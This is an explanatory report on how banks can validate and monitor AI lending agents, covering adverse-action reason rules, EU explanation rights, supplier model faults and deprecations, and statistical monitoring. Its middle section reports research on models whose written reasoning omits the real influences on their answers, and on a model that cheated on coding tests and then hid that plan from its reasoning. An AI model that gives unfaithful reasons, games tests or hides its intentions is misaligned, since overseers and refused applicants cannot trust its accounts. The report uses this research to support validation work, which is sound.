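A lender can keep every document its agent read and still not know why the agent refused an applicant. In the United States and the European Union, the applicant has a right to some explanation, and an inaccurate one can break the law even if the refusal was sound.

### Specific reasons under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (U.S. Code, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, 2021) gives every applicant a lender turns down the right to a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal. The right also covers some changes to existing credit, such as worse terms on one customer's account. An agent that manages credit cards can therefore trigger the same duty as one that decides applications.

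Under Regulation B's notification rules (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*), a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. For consumer credit, the notice must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing the lender's "internal standards or policies" is not enough, nor is saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A notice that cited only an AI agent's assessment would presumably be insufficient too.

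According to the official commentary on the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and this requirement is the difficult one for an agent to meet.

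CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, such as "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender can't tick the closest item if the real factor is missing from the list. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Many lenders will want a program that converts an agent's paragraph of reasons into one of these standard phrases. The program could make the notice inaccurate even if the agent's reasons were accurate, so the validator should test it separately.

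The commentary has different rules for different kinds of decision system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), from the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" from key attributes. Any method other than a statistically sound scoring system is "judgmental". An agent that chooses what to look up and then writes a credit memo seems to belong in the judgmental category. For judgmental systems, the reasons must relate to factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. This wording fits badly when an agent refuses someone automatically, because no person makes the decision. Even so, a lender could hardly use the poor fit to escape the general requirement of accuracy.

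Many lending agents will work alongside a scorecard. If an applicant passes the scorecard and the agent then refuses her, the reasons must come from the agent's assessment, even if the scorecard considered the same facts. If her score is borderline and the agent decides the case, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the agent's assessment. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the refusal notice must name the bankruptcy.

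The sources an agent consults can also change what the notice must contain. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained such a record. If the agent got the applicant's rental history from a credit reporting agency, the notice must name the agency and mention her rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. If the agent got the history from her landlord, she can instead ask the lender what kind of information it used. Because two runs may consult different sources and so require different notices, the lender has to write the notice from the record of the run that produced the decision.

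### Are the circulars on complex algorithms still in force?

The CFPB once addressed this problem in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that use AI and rely on the sample checklist even when it omits the real reason.

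Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The bureau explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it would issue guidance only when guidance was necessary and would reduce the burden on firms. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, and the withdrawn circulars mostly applied those rules. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes in the bureau's 2026 amendments, which took effect on 21 July, and none concerns statements of reasons. Lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents, and the consumer law centre NCLC (2025) has published advice on citing them in court. However, the bureau announced that it would reduce its own enforcement, so a lender may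 be less likely to face a federal case over a bad notice.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 circular. The bureau's own publications are a safer basis for a lender's policy, and a compliance team should check that the new circular appears there before citing it.

States are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). Colorado's rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Showing the data is easier than giving the reason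 for a decision, because a complete record of the run already contains the data.

### Explanation rights in the European Union

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person significantly affected by a firm's solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank may therefore still be subject to the rule if its agent only recommends refusals but its underwriters almost always agree.

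In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a firm objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

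Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a firm bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People have this right only if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act's duties for high-risk credit systems begin in December 2027.

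These laws mix explanations of how a system works with explanations of individual decisions. A bank could explain its system by saying that the agent reads the application, a credit report and a year of bank statements, and compares them with the bank's credit policy. Even if this were accurate, an applicant would still not know why the bank refused her. The bank could explain the refusal by saying that her debts are too high for her income, but that would reveal almost nothing about how the agent works.

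| Law | About this decision | About the system |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal reasons | Nothing |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The data used in the refusal | The fact that the bank used AI |
| GDPR, Article 15 | How the person's own data led to the result | The procedure and principles applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | The system's role in the procedure |

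A validator can use design documents and logs as evidence for most of the right-hand column. The left-hand column, except for Colorado's entry, requires evidence of what determined the outcome in an individual applicant's case.

### Can the agent explain itself?

The agent is the obvious source of reasons, since it usually writes some before its verdict. Whether a lender may rely on them depends partly on what "actually considered" means. On a weak reading, the agent considered the applicant's debts if it fetched them and mentioned them in its memo, which the lender can prove from the log. On a stronger reading, the debts must have contributed to the refusal. The stronger reading fits the regulation better, because the regulation requires the principal reasons for the refusal, not a list of what the lender looked at.

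A validator can test an agent's stated reasons in an afternoon by showing it the same file a hundred times with one number changed. Nobody can run this test on an underwriter, because her memory of the file can't be erased. One could fairly object that lenders have always taken an underwriter's word for it, and that no regulator makes underwriters prove their reasons by experiment, even though psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give confident but wrong accounts of what influenced them. But a bank that could check an agent's reasons so easily would have trouble explaining why it hadn't.

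Researchers have run many such checks on language models, though rarely for loan decisions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two early models multiple-choice questions and added something that should not have affected the answer, such as a remark that the user thought a particular option was right. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the addition.

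Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. They cut the reasoning off at various points and made the model answer immediately. On three of eight tests, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the answer was largely fixed before the model wrote its reasoning. On a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how the model reached its answer when the model needs it to work something out, such as a debt ratio, than when the answer seems obvious from the start.

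Newer models that reason at length explained their answers more faithfully, but not faithfully enough for a lender. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked each question with and without a hint, such as a line of metadata containing the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Claude's unfaithful explanations were also longer than its faithful ones, so the detail in a memo is not evidence that it gives the model's actual reasons.

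These experiments planted an influence on purpose. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead asked ordinary questions in both directions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models answered "yes" both times, or "no" both times, and gave false facts to support their answers. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can be very consistent on plain factual questions and still fail to mention an influence from its input.

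A loan file contains many possible influences of that kind. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the 2026 paper with the pair of loan applications in good and bad English, describes an automatic search for them. A language model proposes features that might affect decisions, the software creates versions of each application with and without each feature, and a statistical test checks whether the decisions differ. The software flags a feature if it changes decisions but the tested model's reasoning does not cite it as a justification. Tests of six models on hiring, loans and university admissions found known biases, such as gender and race, and others nobody had specified in advance, including the formality of the applicant's writing.

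Training can make the problem worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often included the plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed such plans, the model learned to leave them out but went on cheating. Counting only the disclosed cheating would have overstated the improvement. The researchers therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

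If a bank notices its lending agent citing applicants' postcodes, removing the postcode from the agent's input is much safer than training or instructing the agent never to mention it. The memos would look better after such training or instruction, but the postcode could still influence the decision, and the bank would have lost the evidence that revealed it.

A bank cannot learn from these percentages how often its own notices are wrong. A model has no good reason to use a hint in an exam question, whereas a high debt ratio is a legitimate reason to refuse an application and may well be the true one. The bank therefore has to test its own agent on its own applications.

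### Changing only the stated reason

A reason for a decision should make a difference to it, so validators can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the agent again. If the agent refused an applicant because of her debts, it should usually approve an otherwise identical applicant with low debts. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment treats information about how different data would have changed the result as a possible form of explanation, so the same test can help validate the agent and explain the decision to the customer.

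Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,400 of it towards existing debts, a ratio of 48%. The bank's limit is 40%. The agent refuses her, and the notice cites "excessive obligations in relation to income". A validator could proceed as follows.

1. Freeze the tools' data and the date, turn off every response cache, and use a new seed for each run.
2. Run the original application 100 times, and record the decision and the stated reasons each time.
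3. Make a copy in which she pays $1,500 towards debts instead of $2,400, which lowers the ratio to 30%. Change the figure wherever the agent might find it, including the credit report and the bank statements. Otherwise the agent may refuse the copy because its documents disagree.
4. Run the copy 100 times and compare the refusal rates.

If lowering the applicant's debts cuts refusals from 92 to 8 per 100 runs, the debts clearly matter. The difference is 84 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 76 to 92. If refusals fall only to 90, the interval is about −6 to 10 points, and lowering her debts would have done her little or no good. Repetition is essential because a single approval of the altered copy could be due to chance.

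A small difference still doesn't prove that the debts played no part, because the applicant may have had two problems, each serious enough for a refusal. If her account was also badly overdrawn eight months ago, for example, the validator can test all four combinations of debts and overdraft. The table shows invented results for four agents, as refusals in 100 runs.

| Version of the application | Only the debts matter | Only the overdraft matters | Either is enough | Both are needed |
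|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 48%, overdraft (the original) | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Ratio 30%, overdraft | 8 | 90 | 90 | 8 |
| Ratio 48%, no overdraft | 91 | 7 | 91 | 7 |
| Ratio 30%, no overdraft | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

All four agents could cite the high debt ratio in all 92 of their refusals of the original application. A validator who measured only how consistently the agents gave the same reasons would give each a perfect score. But the notice is accurate for the first agent, false for the second, and probably incomplete for the other two, because the overdraft was also a principal reason for their decisions.

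An agent could consistently give the wrong reason for a refusal because a ratio above the bank's limit is the easiest fact in the file to cite. A model that has to justify a refusal will tend to choose that ratio, whether or not it determined the decision. Greedy decoding or a fixed seed would make the wrong reason more consistent. The risk is greatest where the program makes a separate model call to write the notice after the decision. That call may receive only the file and the word "refuse", and will produce the reasons that usually go with them. A validator can expose this by telling the model that the agent approved the applicant. If the model explains the approval just as fluently, it is justifying whatever decision it receives.

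Raising the applicant's income to $8,000 would also lower her debt ratio to 30%. If that changes the decision but cutting her debt payments does not, the agent is responding to income, which is a different item on the sample checklist. The validator can also lower the ratio in stages, to 44%, 41%, 39% and 36%. An agent that applies the policy should change its decision at about 40%. If the decision changes at 45%, the agent may be using an old version of the policy.

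Suppose an agent cited an applicant's debts when refusing her, and a validator then lowers those debts in an altered copy of the application. The agent might refuse her again and now cite her short employment, which was just as short in the original. It may have had several grounds all along, but the validator should suspect that it decides first and finds a reason later.

The test also shows when there is no good reason to give. Suppose the agent refuses the original application in 30 of 100 runs and the low-debt copy in 2. The debts made a refusal more likely, but most runs approved her despite them, so she was refused partly by chance, which no item on the checklist covers. It is better to send such applicants to an underwriter than to let the agent refuse them on its own.

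These are fresh reruns, so they measure how the agent generally treats this applicant, but the run that refused her may have taken an unusual path. To examine that run, the validator can replay the stored record up to the last model call, change the debt figures in the text, and run only that call many times. Changing the figures alone is not enough if the agent's earlier notes already contain a conclusion such as "debts far too high, likely refusal", because that conclusion would remain in the text.

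A bank can't run this test on every refusal, but a sample is enough to check each common reason. Testing 50 refused applicants who were given the same reason, with 20 runs of each original application and 20 of its altered copy, would take 2,000 runs. The test's main weakness is that it only covers factors somebody thought of. Changing debts would not have revealed the effect of bad English, so a search like the one in *Biases in the Blind Spot* is a useful addition.

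### Other ways to produce reasons

Lenders solved a simpler version of this problem for scorecards. One method permitted under the commentary is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. If an applicant got 15 points for her debts against an average of 40, and 22 for length of residence against 30, the lender lists her debts first. This works because the total score is a sum, so each shortfall is exactly how much that factor lowered her total relative to the average.

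An agent has no such sum, but attribution methods try to construct one. The best known uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the things that contributed to it. With two factors, the share of the debts is the average of their effect without the overdraft and their effect with it:

$$\phi_{\text{debts}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(\text{debts}) - r(\text{neither})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(\text{both}) - r(\text{overdraft})\right]$$

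Here $r$ is the refusal rate when the named problems are present. For the agent in the table that refuses if either problem is present, the debts get ½(91 − 6) + ½(92 − 90) = 43.5 points. For the agent that refuses only if both are present, they get ½(7 − 5) + ½(92 − 8) = 43 points. The shares are almost the same, but paying off her debts would get the applicant approved by the second agent and would do almost nothing with the first. The full set of refusal rates is more useful than the shares, at least when there are only a few factors. With ten factors there are 1,024 combinations, so in practice software estimates the shares from a sample, which adds further error.

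An endnote in the withdrawn 2022 circular sensibly warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation. One way to do so is to change the factor that the explanation gives the largest share and rerun the agent.

Evidence links take less work. The program requires the agent to link each reason to specific entries in the record, and ordinary code checks the links. The code would find the $2,400 in the credit report and the $5,000 in the payslips, and recompute the debt ratio of 48%. This catches invented figures, misread documents and reasons based on another customer's file, but it can't show that a cited fact influenced the decision. In the pair of applications in good and bad English, the low credit score was real, and a link to it would have passed every check. If a second language model checks the links,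 it should see the evidence without the agent's argument, because Khatchadourian's classifier allowed far more unjustified referrals when it could read the agent's reasoning.

Reasons are most reliable when an explicit rule makes the decision. If the bank's program calculates the ratio and refuses anyone above 40%, the high ratio is necessarily the reason, and the commentary on automatic refusals requires the notice to state it. A rule that the program consults only after the agent has chosen to refuse can supply a plausible reason, but it may not be the real one.

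The agent may also supply the rule's inputs. Suppose an applicant with an income of $5,000 a month pays $1,900 a month on her loans and sends her sister another $300. If the agent treats the $300 as a gift, her ratio is 38% and she passes, but if it treats the $300 as a debt repayment, her ratio is 44% and she is refused. The notice would accurately cite her obligations, but the refusal would depend on how the agent had classified one bank transfer. The validator should therefore test that classification with repeated runs as well.

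## What systems in use have shown

The tests described so far are designed to find problems that somebody has already thought of. Services in use have had faults that their suppliers' tests missed. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), describes three overlapping faults, all in the systems that run the company's models.

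| Fault | What went wrong | When | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August; fixed on 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | Tokens that should almost never appear got high probabilities, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Token selection | The software could drop the most probable token | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably also Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 |

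The token-selection fault matters most for a validator. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to FP32. Different operations could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it on 26 August, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

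Suppose a lending model gives "approve" a probability of 95% and "refuse" 5%. An ordinary rounding difference would almost never reverse that decision, because the logits differ by about 3. But if the software drops the top token, the model writes "refuse". The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic took 30 days to fix the routing fault. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, but the company did not at first connect the two. Its benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations with errors. The overlapping faults also had different symptoms on different hardware, so they looked like random variation.

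The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its peak on 31 August. Even the lower rate matters for agents, because if 0.8% of calls fail independently, about 8% of ten-call runs will include at least one failure. In practice the misrouting was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

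Exposure to the faults also depended on where a customer bought the model. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not occur. A bank that validated Claude through Amazon and then used it directly from Anthropic could have encountered faults that were absent during validation.

Customers learned of the faults late. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved problems with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Three days later it added that one of the problems had also affected Opus 3. When users complained about an earlier model in 2024, Anthropic employee Jason Clinton assured them that "the model file never changes" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A model's behaviour can change even if its file does not, which may be what happened in 2025.

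### Faults in the program around the model

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes Anthropic made in spring 2026 that harmed Claude Code and the company's toolkit for building agents. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it released a change meant to discard old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug caused the program to keep discarding it at every later turn. On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the length of answers, which lowered the quality of the code. The changes did not affect the service that runs the models, so a bank that tested only single model calls would have found nothing wrong.

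A lending agent could easily run into a bug like the second one while waiting for an applicant's payslip. A test with recorded tool results might never trigger it, because the results come back immediately. Some frozen cases should therefore include realistic delays.

Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. A bank that keeps its agent's paths can make a similar comparison, for example by tracking how often the agent reads the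 bank statements before it starts the credit memo.

### When the model is no longer available

Suppliers also change models on purpose. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-4's answers on some tasks had changed considerably between its March and June versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists March and October 2026 as the shutdown dates for those versions, so nobody can now repeat the comparison through the company's ordinary service.

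Using a dated version protects a bank from having its model silently replaced, but only until the supplier retires that version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*. In a version of the policy from about 2024, it promised six months' notice and at least a year of availability. OpenAI sets different minimums for different kinds of model, as does AWS in *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon's service.

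| Supplier and type of model | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Amazon, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most, 45 days for others |

OpenAI may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

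After a model is retired, requests to it return an error, so its decisions cannot be rerun. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version date is 29 September 2025, retired on Anthropic's own service on 30 November 2026, after about 14 months. A lender that used this model would still have to keep records of its refusals for the 25 months Regulation B requires, but could no longer measure how often the model would have refused the same applicants. Research has the same problem, since Mehta tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Khatchadourian's financial experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired in June.

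Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its released models, but it does not keep them all in service because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for continued access to a model after its shutdown date. A bank that needs to be able to rerun a model for the whole retention period should negotiate such access before launch, or run an open model and keep the weights itself.

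Sixty days is also a short time to validate a replacement. Deloitte's 2025 survey found that banks validated 39% of their models annually and the rest on cycles of several years. The recommended replacement may change too. In August 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-5 was still due to shut down on 11 December.

Suppliers also withdraw settings and testing tools. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its product for testing models, to shut down on 30 November. A bank should keep its test cases and scoring program in its own files, where a supplier's decisions cannot affect them.

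### What firms report about validation

Surveys suggest that banks check AI models more before launch than afterwards. Risk.net, a trade publication, studied 44 banks in 2026 and found that strong validation before deployment "gives way to ad hoc escalation of breaches". It also published the article *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Generative AI includes tools that summarise meetings, so the figure does not mean that a third of banks run lending agents without logs.

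Almost one-third of the banks covered in *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* had partly automated their testing of generative AI. Some use one language model to judge another's output, but few rely on this to approve a model without human sign-off.

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that most banks classed Microsoft's Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools, and so did not validate them before deployment. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* found that fewer than 30% of European banks had brought generative and agentic AI into their model risk frameworks. The others may still have controls. ProSight, reporting on a 2026 survey, describes a trend towards listing AI in a separate inventory, which may have its own review process. The same survey found that banks of all sizes lacked the staff they wanted for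 managing model risk.

In April 2026, 36% of 230 US banking professionals named model governance and validation as the greatest challenge to expanding AI safely, according to Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index*. Asked where their bank was *least prepared*, 34% chose procedures for shutting a model down and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker covered the survey under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The answers do not show that 72% of banks lack either, because even a well-prepared bank has a weakest area, and the respondents were individuals, several of whom may have worked at the same bank.

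Older official figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI and that foundation models, general-purpose models such as language models, made up 17% of AI uses (summarised in Lewis Silkin, 2024). The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reported that an updated survey was under way.

All of these surveys rely on what firms report about themselves, and consultancies and software vendors that sell help with governance ran several of them. The surveys are useful for finding out which practices exist, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a bank validates a particular agent. None of the figures measures how often an agent's decisions change.

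### What examiners reportedly ask

Reuters reported in June 2026 that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending (printed in The Standard as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). They asked whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, who had the authority to shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. One source said examiners also wanted to know how a bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach. The examiners asked these questions to gather information, not yet to prescribe any practice.

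Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that by October US regulators were also asking about Chinese-developed models, agents used in cyber defence, and banks' ability to control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

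The June story relied on three unnamed people and the October one on six. The Federal Reserve declined to comment on the first story, and the OCC did not respond. Neither report shows how many banks received a given question or what answer satisfied the examiner. The general picture is still credible because a government agency had described similar activity publicly. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) notes that the Government Accountability Office said in May 2025 that some regulators were conducting examinations focused on AI.

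None of the reported questions is about repeatability, but examiners may still consider it. An agent that exceeds its authority once in a thousand runs raises a question about control as well as repeatability. The OCC's November framework is not binding, but Schroeder (2026) observes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

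### Monitoring after approval

Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must address the risks of generative and agentic AI, even though regulators have signalled that the technology is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Validation before launch would not have caught the faults in Anthropic's models, because they appeared in models customers were already using. A bank can combine three kinds of monitoring.

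The first is a frozen set of cases that the agent decides at regular intervals. Each case has fixed documents, tool data and dates, and a reference decision, which may be the agent's usual decision at validation or one that underwriters agreed on. The requests should take the same route as real applications, with response caches off and a new seed each time. The bank should spread them over the day and week, because some faults depend on server load. It should compare the evidence the agent gathered as well as its decisions.

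Frozen cases gradually stop resembling real applicants, so underwriters also need to review a random sample of live decisions, both approvals and refusals. They should decide each case before seeing the agent's answer, which might otherwise influence them. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no serious error, the bank can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 1%. Having two underwriters separately review some of the same files shows how much of the disagreement with the agent is ordinary disagreement between people.

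Finally, the bank needs triggers that it has agreed in advance, together with a named person who can act on them.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier announces a retirement | Begin validating a replacement at once |
| The bank changes the model, instructions or tools | Run the frozen set before release; revalidate if the change is material |
| The supplier reports a fault, or the system fingerprint changes | Run the frozen set and review recent decisions |
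| The frozen set exceeds its limit | Repeat the run, send live cases to underwriters and look for the cause |
| Reviewers find one severe error | Suspend the agent for similar cases and search past decisions |

### Setting an alarm

Suppose the bank runs 200 frozen cases every week, and 16 of them, or 8%, normally differ from their reference decision. If every case has the same 8% chance of differing, independently of the others, the count follows a binomial distribution. Its standard deviation is

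$$\sigma = \sqrt{200 \times 0.08 \times 0.92} \approx 3.8.$$

Three standard deviations above 16 is about 27.5, so the alarm goes off at 28 or more. An unchanged agent would reach 28 in about 0.28% of runs, or roughly once in seven years of weekly testing.

Assuming an equal 8% chance for every case is convenient but probably wrong, because clear cases rarely change and borderline ones often do. Quite different agents can have the same average of 16.

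| Why 16 cases differ on average | Standard deviation | Three-sigma alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 200 cases differs 8% of the time | 3.8 | 28 |
| 32 borderline cases differ half the time, the others never | 2.8 | 25 |
| The same 16 cases always differ | 0 | 17 |

The bank should therefore run the whole set perhaps 20 times before launch and measure how much the count varies. If it runs its own model in a deterministic mode, with everything else fixed, it should find out why any decision changed. A count of four or fewer is also suspicious. The agent may have improved, or somebody may have turned on a response cache.

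Small changes can go unnoticed for a long time. If the rate rises from 8% to 10%, each weekly run has only about a 4% chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 28, so the alarm would take about 23 weeks on average. A bank with 100,000 applications a year could make nearly 900 extra deviating decisions in that time. Adding up 12 weekly runs makes such a rise easier to detect. At 8%, the expected total is 192 and the three-sigma alarm threshold is 232. A rise to 10% would set off that alarm about 72% of the time.

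The alarm could also have missed Anthropic's routing fault. At the fault's peak, when it affected 16% of requests, about 32 of the 200 cases would have gone to the wrong servers. If misrouting had changed a quarter of the decisions among them that normally matched, the number of mismatches would have risen to about 23. A run earlier in August, when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, would have included only one or two misrouted cases.

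A total also doesn't show which cases changed, so the bank needs to compare the results case by case. The stated reasons can become false even when the decisions stay the same.

The largest gap in the weekly run is that it can miss rare, severe errors. Suppose the agent approves a plainly fraudulent application once in a thousand attempts. Even if all 200 frozen cases were such applications, a weekly run would have an 18% chance of including at least one approval. A single approval would raise the count by one, far too little to trigger the alarm. The bank has to flag each such approval, whatever the total, and block it with a separate fraud check that the agent cannot override.

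## A worked validation of a lending agent

Suppose a bank has built an agent to help with unsecured personal loans of up to $15,000. The agent reads the application, payslips and bank statements, calls a credit bureau tool, and recommends approval or refusal with reasons. An underwriter makes the final decision. The agent uses a hosted language model at the supplier's default settings. The bank expects 100,000 applications a year, a quarter of them from self-employed people, and asks an independent validator whether it can start using the agent.

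The bank and its results are invented. Official texts support most of the validation steps in general terms, but the bank has to choose the numbers itself. Neither the April 2026 guidance from the FDIC and two other agencies nor the OCC framework binds the bank here, so the validator draws on both by choice.

| Step | Basis in official texts | Constructed for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use and risk tier | OCC framework: document the use; classify it by consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight | The loan limit, the tier and the test of underwriters |
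| Conceptual soundness | April guidance: assess the design; benchmarks may be more practical than theory | The division of work between model and code |
| Test design | Both texts: rigour may depend on materiality | The numbers of cases and runs; the formulas are standard statistics |
| Outcomes | April guidance: compare outputs with real outcomes and the bank's own thresholds | The reference decisions and every threshold |
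| Replay | OCC framework: documentation and auditability | The search for the first difference between runs |
| Reasons | Regulation B, which is binding: reasons must be specific and accurate | The changed-factor test |
| Monitoring | Both texts | The second run on live applications |
| Approval with conditions | April guidance: limits on use where validation is incomplete | The conditions themselves |

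### Permitted use and risk tier

The validator first needs a written description of the agent's job. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that this description may include who or what can invoke the agent, a detail developers easily forget. If the bank's marketing system could also call this agent to choose customers for loan offers, the agent would be doing a job that nobody had tested. The validator therefore limits the agent to complete applications from individuals, submitted through the loan system. The agent may read the file and order one credit report, but it may not contact the applicant or release money.

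The risk tier depends partly on the transfer of agency, meaning how much of a decision passes from people to software. An underwriter formally decides every case, but one who spends two minutes on each file and accepts 98% of the recommendations has handed over most of the decision. During a pilot, the bank could put 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into the underwriters' queue and withhold the resulting decisions from customers. If the underwriters catch only 20, their review probably removes less than half of the agent's errors.

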